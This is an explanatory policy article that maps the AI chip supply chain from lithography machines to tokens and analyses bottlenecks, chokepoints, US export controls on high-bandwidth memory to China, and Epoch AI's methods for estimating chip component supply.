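# Mapping the AI supply chain for policy, from chipmaking equipment to tokens

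## What are the links between a chipmaking machine and a token?

The AI supply chain is the series of industries that turns raw materials into the output of AI systems. Its final product is the token, a unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads and writes. Producing tokens requires AI chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which train and run AI models. Factories in several countries make these chips, using machines that very few firms can build. Analysts call each stage of the chain a link, and describe links as upstream if they are nearer to the raw materials and machines, or downstream if they are nearer to the final user.

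Nvidia's Rubin, the GPU in the company's newest systems, illustrates the route from chipmaking machine to token, since nearly every other AI chip follows the same one.

### Materials and machines

A Rubin chip starts as quartz, which refiners turn into extremely pure silicon. Wafer makers melt the silicon, grow a large crystal from it over several days, then slice the crystal into thin discs, called wafers, and polish them. Wafers for advanced chips are 300 millimetres across, as Grunewald and Phenicie explain in *How AI Chips Are Made*. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, both Japanese, are the largest wafer producers. A chip factory, or fab, also uses metals for wiring, light-sensitive coatings, and gases such as neon, which some lithography lasers need.

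Chipmaking equipment means the machines in a fab. Some deposit thin films on the wafer, some etch the films away, some inspect the result, and lithography machines print the circuit pattern with light. The big makers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. They buy lenses, mirrors, lasers and precision parts from thousands of suppliers. ASML's most advanced machines cost up to $300 million, according to RTÉ.

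Two kinds of lithography matter for AI chips, deep ultraviolet (DUV) and extreme ultraviolet (EUV), and the difference between them is mostly the wavelength of the light. A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature that a machine can print:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the size of that feature, λ the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) a measure of how well the optics gather and focus light, and k₁ a factor for everything else in the process. The highest-resolution DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres, or billionths of a metre, with an NA of 1.35, so CD is 143 × k₁ nanometres. A standard EUV machine uses 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, so CD is 41 × k₁ nanometres. With the same k₁, EUV prints features about three and a half times finer. A fab can make up part of the difference by printing one layer in several DUV passes, but this takes more masks and steps and produces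 more faulty chips.

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. Fabs reserve them for the densest layers of the most advanced chips. ASML and two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon, sell DUV machines, which still print most of the layers in the world's chips.

All of this equipment takes a long time to arrive. ASML used to need about 22 weeks to build and test an EUV machine and is trying to cut that to 15 or 16, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster as AI demand*, and customers wait more than a year between order and delivery. Chips from a new production line then take more than another year to reach shops, according to an estimate in heise's *Lithography systems*, which makes the total more than two years from order to product.

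### Design and the logic wafer

Nvidia is a fabless company, meaning it designs chips but owns no fab. It pays a foundry, a manufacturer that makes chips for other firms, to produce them. AMD, Broadcom, Google and Amazon also design AI chips in the United States, and Huawei designs them in China.

Designers start from performance targets and the foundry's kit of technical rules for a particular manufacturing process. They write an abstract description of the circuit, add licensed, ready-made blocks, and use specialised software, chiefly from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence, to convert the description into a physical layout. They then simulate the design and check it for errors repeatedly, because a mistake costs far less to fix before the chip is made. The result is a set of design files. Grunewald and Phenicie estimate that designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer. Google's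 record is consistent with this. It deployed its second TPU 27 months after its first, and each of the next two generations 15 months after the previous one, though the design periods may have overlapped.

Mask makers use the files to produce photomasks, the stencils that light passes through (or reflects off, in EUV) to carry the pattern to the wafer. Rubin's foundry is TSMC of Taiwan, the leading manufacturer of AI chips. It competes with Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States.

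The fab then builds the chips in layers, repeating the same steps for each one. As ASML describes the process, machines deposit a film on the wafer and coat it with photoresist, a light-sensitive layer. The lithography machine projects the pattern onto the photoresist, and baking and developing fix it there. Reactive gases then etch away the exposed material. Where the silicon needs different electrical properties, another machine fires charged atoms into it. Finally, the fab strips off the remaining photoresist, completing the layer. The first layers form the transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and later layers form the metal wiring that connects them. Because each machine handles the whole wafer, the fab makes trillions of transistors at once.

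The result is a logic wafer, a silicon disc that carries the computing parts of many chips. Each rectangle on it is called a die. Some dies have defects, and the share that works is called the yield.

### Memory and packaging

AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies beside the computing die, so that the processor spends less time waiting for data. Memory makers fabricate these dies on separate wafers, stack them and connect the layers vertically through the silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply HBM. It takes months to produce, but production runs in parallel with that of the logic dies.

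Advanced packaging joins the computing dies and the HBM into one AI chip. TSMC's version is called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. TSMC tests the logic wafer, cuts it into dies, and places the working dies next to the memory stacks on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. It then mounts the assembly on a base. Nvidia's older H100 is a simple example, with one GPU die in the middle and room for six memory stacks around it. ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States also package chips, though mostly less advanced ones.

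ASML says it takes up to six months to turn a bare wafer into a finished chip. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, gives a range from 12 weeks to more than six months, depending on complexity. For AI chips, the later steps are better known. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research institute's estimates of chip components, allows one to four weeks for testing and cutting the wafer, then about eight weeks for packaging, assembly and final tests. Subtracting these 9 to 12 weeks from ASML's limit of six months, or 26 weeks, leaves 14 to 17 weeks for processing the wafer in the fab.

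Published lags are not always measured from the same point. Epoch AI's method assumes that a logic wafer leaves the fab ten weeks before the chip is sold, while a separate Epoch AI analysis puts the fabrication of logic dies 16 weeks before shipment. The longer figure probably includes some time in the fab, so treating the two as the same lag can assign wafers to the wrong quarter.

### Racks, buildings and power

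Before Rubin chips can be used, server makers mount them on circuit boards, add ordinary processors, networking and cooling, and fit everything into a cabinet called a rack. One Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's Vera central processors, with switches that let them work as a single system. The companies that build such racks include Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron from Taiwan, Dell, HPE and Supermicro from the United States, and Lenovo from China. Assembly and testing usually take weeks. Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*, counts more than 350 factory sites across 30 countries that supply the parts.

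The racks go to a data centre, a building that provides electricity, cooling and fast connections. Its capacity is usually measured in megawatts rather than floor space, because power limits how many chips it can run. A few companies, known as hyperscalers, own very large numbers of data centres. The main ones are the American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Two other American companies, Oracle and CoreWeave, also rent out AI computing, and Alibaba leads in China. All of these companies build data centres both at home and abroad.

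A large data centre commonly takes one to three years to build, and connecting it to the grid can take longer. A country may have plenty of electricity but lack the substation or transmission line needed to deliver it to the right place. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, gives the example of west London, where data centres had helped to use up local grid capacity. From 2022, some housing developers there were told that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection.

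### The model: training and inference

AI labs are at the downstream end of the chain and supply the models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are American or belong to American companies; DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese, and Mistral is French. Some own data centres and others rent. They use chips both to train models and to run them.

Training creates the model. Thousands of chips together process a huge body of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, to improve its predictions. A large training run takes weeks or months and uses a lot of electricity. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* cites an estimate of 50 gigawatt-hours for OpenAI's GPT-4. The lab can then copy and use the trained parameters as often as it likes.

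Inference is running the trained model to produce output. Software splits a user's request into tokens, and the model processes them and calculates which tokens are likely to come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, completing a short answer in seconds. The chips must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from memory during this process, which is one reason HBM matters so much. Labs mainly sell the output by the million tokens to businesses that connect their own software to the model, and by subscription to chatbot users, as Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*.

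Much of the same hardware can be used either to train models or to answer requests. A chip answers no requests while it is being used for training, so the number of chips alone does not determine how many tokens they produce.

### Equipment lasts, output flows

About 95% of the lithography machines that ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, many of them with a second owner. A recent EUV model can expose 220 wafers an hour, but each wafer returns for multiple layers, so the number of finished wafers is lower. The machines are a stock, measured at a given moment, while the wafers are a flow, measured per hour or per year.

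Chips, like the machines that make them, last for years and produce a flow of output, in this case tokens. A chip's useful life can end before it breaks, once newer chips do the same work with less electricity.

To illustrate the delays, suppose a new production line makes 1,000 AI chips a month and each chip is used for five years. After two years, 24,000 chips are in use. If the line then shuts down, chip production stops immediately, but token output does not fall for another three years, until the oldest chips are retired. If the line keeps running, the number of chips in use reaches 60,000 at the end of year five and stays there, because each month's new chips then only replace old ones.

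Adding up chips of different generations requires a common unit. Analysts often use the H100-equivalent, which is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 when calculating with 8-bit numbers, a compact format. A chip with four times that peak counts as four H100-equivalents.

NVIDIA advertises AI data centres as "token factories", but tokens, unlike wafers and chips, cannot be stockpiled when demand is low, because a data centre has to receive a question before it can answer it. If a chip that can produce 1,000 tokens a second stands idle for eight hours, the capacity to produce 28.8 million tokens is lost. Operators can fill some of the idle time with training or with jobs that are not urgent.

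### Bottlenecks and chokepoints

A bottleneck is the link whose capacity currently limits total output. Suppose the world can make enough logic dies for 10 million AI chips in a year, enough HBM for 6 million and enough packaging for 8 million. Memory is the bottleneck because it limits output to 6 million chips, and extra logic capacity would not raise output. If memory makers expand to 9 million, output rises only to 8 million, because packaging becomes the bottleneck. In actual chip production, packaging was the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, and then memory took its place, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

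A chokepoint is a link controlled by so few firms or countries that they could deny others access to it, whether or not supply is scarce now. Analysts often begin by calculating the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which measures concentration by adding up the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. Four equal suppliers score 2,500 (4 × 25²), while a single supplier scores the maximum of 10,000 (100²).

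The inputs that limit production are not always the ones a few suppliers could withhold. A handful of firms could withhold chip-design software, but it hardly ever limits how many chips the world produces, because another copy costs almost nothing to make. Lack of a grid connection can delay a data centre for years, though no small group of firms or countries could cut off the world's electricity supply.

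A link can be both a chokepoint and a bottleneck. EUV lithography has been a chokepoint for as long as ASML has been the only company making the machines, even in years when packaging or memory limited the supply of AI chips. It may now also become a bottleneck. According to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), ASML expects its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand and is looking for ways to expand further.

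## Why model the whole chain instead of one link?

In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. How much this reduced Chinese production of AI chips depended on how many computing dies Chinese firms could get, how much memory they had already stockpiled, and whether they could rent foreign chips instead. Estimating the effect therefore required data on these other links as well as on memory sales.

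There are four main reasons to model the links together. The scarcest input limits output, firms can get around a control at one link by using another link, some controls take years longer than others to have an effect, and the costs and benefits of a control fall on different countries. All four have exceptions, and modeling one link is enough for some decisions.

### The scarcest input

A minimum function expresses the idea of a bottleneck as a formula, on the assumption that every AI chip needs dies, memory and packaging in fixed proportions:

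AI chips = min(D, H / h, P)

D is the number of chips for which there are enough working dies, H is the number of HBM stacks, h is the number of stacks in each chip, and P is the number of chips that packaging plants can assemble.

A hypothetical country has dies for 4 million chips, 12 million HBM stacks, and packaging for 2 million chips. Each chip needs 8 stacks, so the country can make min(4, 12/8, 2) = 1.5 million chips. A foreign ban that halves its supply of dies does not reduce output, because the remaining dies are enough for 2 million chips. A ban that removes a third of its HBM stacks cuts output to 1 million.

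China's largest designer of AI chips, Huawei, was in a similar position in 2025. Its Ascend chips use dies from SMIC, China's leading foundry, and until 2025 they relied on imported memory. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated that China had obtained 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips at about eight stacks each. They expected the main Chinese memory maker, CXMT, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, although SMIC could have made dies for more than 5 million. If they were right, a modest further cut in China's supply of dies would not have changed how many chips Huawei could make that year. Epoch AI also identifies HBM as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production.

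The minimum function fits HBM better than it fits logic. Epoch AI found that the four largest American designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic capacity. They could therefore get more logic wafers by outbidding phone and computer makers, whereas getting more HBM generally required new production lines. A shortage of logic first raises its price, so a model that treats the logic supply as fixed will exaggerate the shortage's effect on AI.

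Chip designers can also change which components they use. Huawei could use slower, more ordinary memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Patel and colleagues consider it unsuitable for leading language models. A fixed requirement for HBM is therefore a fair approximation, at least for chips meant to run those models.

The same reasoning applies downstream, to electricity. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that a country that cannot supply data centres with power at gigawatt scale will lose its advantage in AI, however many chips it has.

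### Ways around a control

The American controls of 2022 and 2023 restricted advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. But Chinese firms could still buy large volumes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and put it into their own chips, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS adds that banning chips achieves little if China can still buy the machines to make them.

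The December 2024 rule therefore covered HBM and also some of the machines that make it. Its own text, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), sets the threshold low enough to catch every HBM stack then in production. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

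China could still get HBM in two ways. CXMT could try to make it domestically, because the US government had not put the company on the Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to receive American technology. HBM could also enter China inside finished chips, because the memory control did not cover HBM already packaged with a processor. BIS reasoned that its existing chip controls were sufficient for those products. But the H20, which contained HBM, was still legal to sell to China at the time because Nvidia had designed it to stay within those controls. According to Patel and colleagues, some firms also shipped non-functional chips containing HBM to China, presumably so that buyers could recover the memory.

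Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. Patel and colleagues report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had access to Nvidia's best chips through Oracle and Google. Controls on physical exports did not apply to such rentals. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) quotes a speech in which an American congressman complained about this.

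The US government acted on this in November 2026 with a new rule, which BIS (2026) said was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a small amount for a company that trains large models. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, according to *US curbs China's remote access to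 AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

These routes only partly offset a control. Patel and colleagues argue that the Chinese government will not let companies move large amounts of data abroad, so rented chips cannot replace all domestic ones. The US can also end a rental, but it cannot recall a chip after allowing its sale. A model has to include an estimate of how much each route replaces, often based on little evidence.

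### A ban on machines works slowly

A ban on chips reduces supply starting with the next shipment, but a ban on chipmaking equipment leaves existing factories running. Those factories may even keep growing for a year or two, because machines that arrived before the ban are still going into production.

Suppose a country imports 400,000 AI chips a year and makes 600,000. Its factories add 100,000 chips to their annual output each year, using imported machines that take two years to install and bring into full use. The table compares a ban on chip imports with a ban on machine imports, assuming the old machines keep working. All the numbers are invented.

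| Year after the ban | Chips with no ban | Chips with a chip ban | Chips with a machine ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100,000 | 700,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 3 | 1,300,000 | 900,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 5 | 1,500,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 7 | 1,700,000 | 1,300,000 | 1,200,000 |

The chip ban does more damage in each of the first five years, the two bans do equal damage in the sixth, and the machine ban does more from the seventh onward. The machine ban does not overtake the chip ban in total chips lost until year eleven. Which ban is better therefore depends on when the government expects AI chips to matter most, which cannot be determined from a supply model.

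Stockpiles delay the effect further. Chinese companies had been buying more HBM since early 2024 and accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year, according to a source in *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024), a Reuters report published by Dawn. BIS announced the rule on 2 December but gave exporters until 31 December to comply with the part on memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China in those four weeks, out of a total of 11.4 million that it supplied directly. Epoch AI gives the same figure for December but may have used the same data.

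Seven million stacks are enough for about 860,000 Ascend 910Cs, at about eight stacks per chip. Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends of all kinds in 2025, so the four-week delay may have let in enough memory for a full year of production. Patel and colleagues did not expect the shortage to limit Huawei until around the end of 2025. Anyone who judged the ban by Huawei's output in the first six months would probably have concluded that it had failed.

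Machines are even easier to stockpile, since a factory can use them for decades. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024. They add that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American controls six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese buyers time to place rush orders.

### Who paid for the memory rule, and who gained

The rule's stated purpose was American national security, but most of the HBM it covered came from South Korea. The US claimed authority over those sales because Samsung and SK Hynix make their memory with American equipment.

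The three suppliers stood to lose very different amounts. Micron, the American supplier, had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023, and SK Hynix had sold out its production for 2024 and nearly all of it for 2025. Samsung depended much more on Chinese customers. In the first quarter of 2025, operating profit at its chip business fell by about 40%, to 1.1 trillion won ($770 million), the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

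The rule explains only part of this. Samsung (2025) named export controls as one reason for lower HBM sales, but it also cited falling prices and customers who were waiting for an improved product. Sales also fell partly because Chinese customers had bought early, during December's rush, as an analyst points out in Fidelity's *Samsung Q1 profit to drop 21% on weak AI chip sales*. Samsung again cited American restrictions when it forecast a 56% fall in operating profit for the second quarter, according to AFP's *Samsung projects a 56% plunge in operating profit, blaming U.S. chip controls* (2025). This time, however, it meant restrictions on AI chips for China, and it also cited a fall in the value of its inventory.

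Epoch AI estimates that four American chip designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, consumed nearly all of the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. Even without the rule, demand from these companies would have absorbed most of the supply that moved from China to the United States. ChinaTalk's *Export Controls and HBM* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast from December 2024 that world demand for HBM would double in 2025. The four designers spent about $20 billion more on HBM in 2025 than in 2024, an increase far larger than the value of Samsung's December shipments to China, which was about $1.4 billion.

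Chinese and American firms also needed different memory. Chinese firms mostly bought HBM2E, two generations behind the HBM3E in the newest American chips, and Samsung had struggled to qualify as a supplier for those chips. Nvidia therefore could not use the stacks that Huawei could no longer buy, and Samsung had to change what it made before the lost Chinese sales could free up memory for American designers. A model that treats all HBM as interchangeable would overstate the American gain and understate the Korean loss.

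### When one link is enough

Whole-chain models take a lot of work to build, and each added link brings more assumptions. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* covers only three components and four designers. It estimates how many chips each company made, adjusting for delays, inventory and chips that export controls left unsold. It then multiplies these numbers by the components in each chip, allowing for faulty ones, and compares the result with world supply. Epoch AI also had to decide how to count half-finished chips. If an Nvidia Blackwell chip was waiting for packaging at the end of a quarter, its logic wafer is counted as used but its memory is not. These choices are reasonable, but an error in one carries into the next, and a model that also includes machines, power and renting requires many more such choices.

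Modeling the whole chain can also lead analysts to answer the wrong question. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* warns of a habit in which "analysts measure what is easily quantifiable, not what matters". It estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but argued that these totals were not decisive because China might need only enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to keep up. This objection applies more to national totals than to linking the stages of production, but whole-chain models tend to produce national totals.

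Some policy questions depend on only one link. A government that wants to keep EUV machines out of China has to control sales and servicing by one company, ASML, and doesn't need to estimate packaging capacity. Adding a smuggler's shell company to the Entity List or requiring data centres to identify their customers also involves only one link.

The basic case for the memory rule was nearly as simple. AI chips need HBM, China's own chips relied on imported HBM, and three companies supplied it. BIS could make that case without a model of the whole chain. But it needed to estimate stockpiles before it gave exporters four weeks to comply, and that meant looking at memory and chip production together, though not at mines or power stations.

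A full model is more useful when a decision involves trade-offs between links or countries, such as choosing between a chip ban and a machine ban, or deciding whether public money should go to memory plants, packaging or the grid. Another such decision arose in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of some chip sales to China that the government had previously presumed it would refuse. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped for use in the United States, which officials can check from sales records. They also require that the exports not divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. To check that, officials have to estimate what the foundry would otherwise have made and for whom. They would also have to look at memory,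 which was scarcer than foundry capacity in 2025, because a chip sold to China could use HBM that an American chip needed even if the foundry had spare capacity.

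## How do analysts get from factory capacity to a number of AI chips?

In principle, analysts can divide the supply of each part by the amount one chip needs, and the smallest result is the number of chips that can be made. But companies publish few of these numbers. TSMC reports revenue instead of wafers and does not disclose its packaging capacity, and memory makers only sometimes say how much of their revenue comes from HBM.

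Epoch AI fills these gaps with estimates in its May 2026 component model, which tracks the parts that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. The model works in the opposite direction, from chips sold to parts, but an analyst can reverse its formulas to get from supply to chips.

### Wafers from revenue

Each quarter TSMC reports how much of its wafer revenue came from each manufacturing process. The leading AI chips of 2024 and 2025 used two families of process, called 3 nm and 5 nm (the names are labels for generations, not measurements). Epoch AI divides the revenue by an estimated price per wafer to get TSMC's wafers, then divides by TSMC's estimated share of capacity to get the world's:

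world wafers = TSMC revenue ÷ price per wafer ÷ TSMC's share

In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC's 3 nm revenue was $8.01 billion. At $20,000 a wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers. If TSMC makes 90% of the world's 3 nm wafers, the world total is about 445,000. The same calculation for 5 nm, with revenue of $10.08 billion and a price of $17,500 a wafer, gives 576,000 wafers for TSMC and 640,000 for the world.

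Epoch AI's estimates range from $17,000 to $22,000 for the price of a 3 nm wafer and from 85% to 95% for TSMC's share. Combining the extremes gives a world total between 383,000 and 554,000.

SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the estimates of Huawei's production, put TSMC's 3 nm shipments that quarter at 385,000 wafers. This excludes other foundries, so the figure to compare it with is the 400,000, which differs by only 4%. The gap was larger earlier in the year, at 13% in the first quarter and 11% in the third. Epoch AI suggests that its fixed price may explain this, because the mix of customers and process versions changes over time. But matching SemiAnalysis would take an average price of about $22,700 in the first quarter and $22,100 in the third, both above the top of Epoch AI's range. Either that range is too narrow or another error contributes to the gap. Epoch AI uses a lower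 price, about $19,000, when it calculates what chips cost to make, and that price would widen the fourth-quarter gap to about 10%.

### Packaging from year-end reports, memory from market shares

A CoWoS wafer is a disc of interposers, each of which will carry the dies and memory of one chip. Industry analysts estimate how many of these wafers TSMC can process per month, usually for the end of a given year. Epoch AI uses reports of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers per month for the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 for the end of 2025, and assumes that capacity grew linearly between those dates.

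At the midpoints, capacity rose from 37,500 to 70,000 wafers a month during 2025, or by about 2,700 each month. It averaged 53,750 wafers a month, which gives a total of 645,000 for the year, with about 125,000 in the first quarter and 198,000 in the fourth. If TSMC opened most of its new lines late in the year, the true total was lower.

Epoch AI estimates the size of the HBM market by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by its market share. If a company earns $2 billion from HBM in a quarter and holds 20% of the market, the whole market is worth $10 billion. The result depends heavily on the share. If the true share were 25%, the market would be worth only $8 billion. The revenue is often an estimate too. For example, SK Hynix said that HBM made up 40% of its revenue from DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in the fourth quarter of 2024. Epoch AI applied that percentage to the company's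 DRAM revenue.

The quarterly estimates rise from $2.5 billion at the start of 2024 to $11.2 billion at the end of 2025. They add up to about $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025, in line with Micron's figures for the whole market. Epoch AI checked its estimates against Micron's figures, so the match is not independent evidence.

### From parts to chips

Three formulas connect chips with parts:

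logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

"Chips per wafer" means the number of chips that fit on one wafer, before any losses. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package usually wastes the dies and memory already attached to it.

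Suppose that in the fourth quarter of 2025 every factory worked on a single chip design with 288 gigabytes of HBM, the amount in Nvidia's B300. The other specifications are invented round numbers: room for 30 chips on a logic wafer, 15 packages on a CoWoS wafer, a die yield of 70%, a packaging yield of 95%, and an HBM price of $15 a gigabyte.

| Part | World supply, Q4 2025 | Needed per finished chip | Chips this supply allows |
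|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm logic wafers | 640,000 | 0.050 wafers | 12.8 million |
| CoWoS wafers | 198,000 | 0.070 wafers | 2.8 million |
| HBM | $11.2 billion | $4,550 | 2.5 million |

HBM is the bottleneck, and the world can make 2.5 million of these chips in the quarter. But if HBM costs $12 a gigabyte, the same $11.2 billion buys enough for 3.1 million chips, and packaging becomes the bottleneck. Logic is far from being the bottleneck, since even a die yield of 50%, the bottom of the range Epoch AI considers typical, would provide enough logic dies for 9 million chips.

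### Delays and unsold chips

Because Epoch AI starts from sales, it has to estimate when the parts were made. It assumes that logic wafers are made ten weeks before the chips are sold. A quarter has 13 weeks, so if sales are steady, chips sold in the first ten weeks used wafers from the previous quarter. Epoch AI therefore moves 10/13 of the wafers, or 77%, back one quarter. For packaging and HBM, it assumes a lag of eight weeks and moves two-thirds back. If a company sold 900,000 chips in the second quarter, the model would place the logic wafers for about 692,000 of them in the first quarter, along with the HBM for 600,000.

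Sales figures also leave out unsold chips. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026: $8.8 billion of finished goods, $8.8 billion of half-finished goods and $3.8 billion of raw materials. Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of this to GPUs, in line with their share of Nvidia's revenue. It then divides that amount by the cost of making a chip to estimate the number of chips, because accountants value inventory at cost. It also assumes that 70% of the half-finished chips have reached packaging and so have used HBM.

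Outside evidence supports at least one of the cost estimates, Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia's H20. When the United States stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of stock. Dividing that amount by Epoch AI's estimate of the cost per chip gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, and separate reports gave the same range for the number stranded.

The delays create another problem at the end of the series, because many of the parts made in late 2025 went into chips sold in early 2026. Epoch AI based its estimate for Google on a forecast from Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs. Broadcom expected $10.7 billion in AI chip revenue for one quarter. Epoch AI subtracted 40% for networking chips, assumed that TPUs made up 85% of the rest, and converted the remaining $5.5 billion into about 441,000 TPUs. The 90% range is wide, from 261,000 to 628,000, and the estimate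 feeds directly into the model's final quarter.

### Packaging eased and memory tightened

Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range, draws a value from each range 10,000 times, and reports the median result. The table shows the share of world supply that the four designers used in three of the quarters.

| Quarter | CoWoS packaging | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
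| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

This is the basis for the finding that the bottleneck moved from packaging to memory during 2025. The evidence for packaging is stronger because Epoch AI compares use with capacity, so a fall to 84% suggests that TSMC had some spare capacity. For HBM, Epoch AI compares use with what suppliers sold. A share of 97% therefore means that almost nobody else bought HBM, but memory makers could still have had idle factories. That is unlikely, since Epoch AI notes that all three suppliers had effectively sold out and that customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines.

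The supply that the model cannot assign to the four designers reflects purchases by other buyers, unused capacity and error. In the fourth quarter of 2024, it was more than a third of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion. The rush to ship Samsung memory to China that December accounts for roughly half of this, so at least some of the unassigned supply is real demand. Epoch AI trusts its annual totals more than its figures for any single quarter. Even for the whole of 2025, the four designers use more HBM than the world produced in about 5% of the model's draws, which is impossible and gives some idea of the error.

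Other analysts' estimates are mostly close to Epoch AI's. JP Morgan put Nvidia's use of CoWoS in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000, and the research firm TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, compared with Epoch AI's 69%. Epoch AI also cites estimates for AMD and Google from the industry website SemiWiki as confirmation of its own, but this is weaker evidence because Epoch AI takes its packaging capacity largely from SemiWiki. The largest disagreement is over Google's use of CoWoS in 2025, which JP Morgan estimates at 96,000 wafers and Epoch AI at 81,000, though JP Morgan may be including chips that Broadcom makes for other customers.

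The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Spending on HBM rose from $12.1 billion to $31.5 billion, logic from $3.1 billion to $7.0 billion, and packaging from $4.0 billion to $8.3 billion. These totals leave out servers, networking and buildings. Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of component cost grew from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. If all the cost estimates were off in the least favourable way, the 63% could be anything from 54% to 73%, but HBM would still be the largest cost. HBM's share grew mainly because each chip carries more memory. The H100 has 80 gigabytes, the H200 has 141 and the B300 has 288.

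### Why Epoch AI has three figures for packaging

Epoch AI has published three figures for the share of CoWoS capacity that the four designers used in 2025: 80% to 85%, about 87%, and over 90%.

The two lower figures are consistent. The range of 80% to 85% covers the months from April onward, after packaging eased, while 87% is the average for the whole year, including the first quarter at 99%. Weighting each quarter's share by its capacity gives about 563,000 of 645,000 wafers, or 87%.

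The figure of over 90% comes from a separate Epoch AI analysis that counts a different year. It compares the chips sold in 2025 with the packaging capacity available from roughly November 2024 to November 2025, to allow for the eight-week lag. Because TSMC was expanding quickly, shifting the period two months earlier lowers the total to between 580,000 and 625,000 wafers. The same 563,000 wafers would be 90% to 97% of that. The analysis also handles inventory differently, for example by assuming that half of the unfinished chips have reached packaging instead of 70%. Its count of wafers used is therefore probably different, but the change of dates is enough to explain the gap.

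The change of dates also explains most of the spread in the logic figures, from 10% to 12%. The model's 10% is a share of about 3.8 million wafers made in calendar 2025. The separate analysis uses a longer lag of 16 weeks for logic, so it takes its supply from an earlier period with only 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. Both shares equal roughly 400,000 wafers for AI chips. The 87% and 10% are the better figures for calendar 2025 because they compare use and supply in the same months.

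### Has logic become scarce since then?

Epoch AI's estimates stop at the end of 2025. In its launch post, Epoch AI expected memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027 and the supply of advanced logic to tighten as new chips such as Rubin moved to 3 nm. Industry forecasts put CoWoS packaging capacity at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. If capacity rises linearly to the midpoint of that range, it would total about 1.02 million wafers for the year, 58% more than in 2025.

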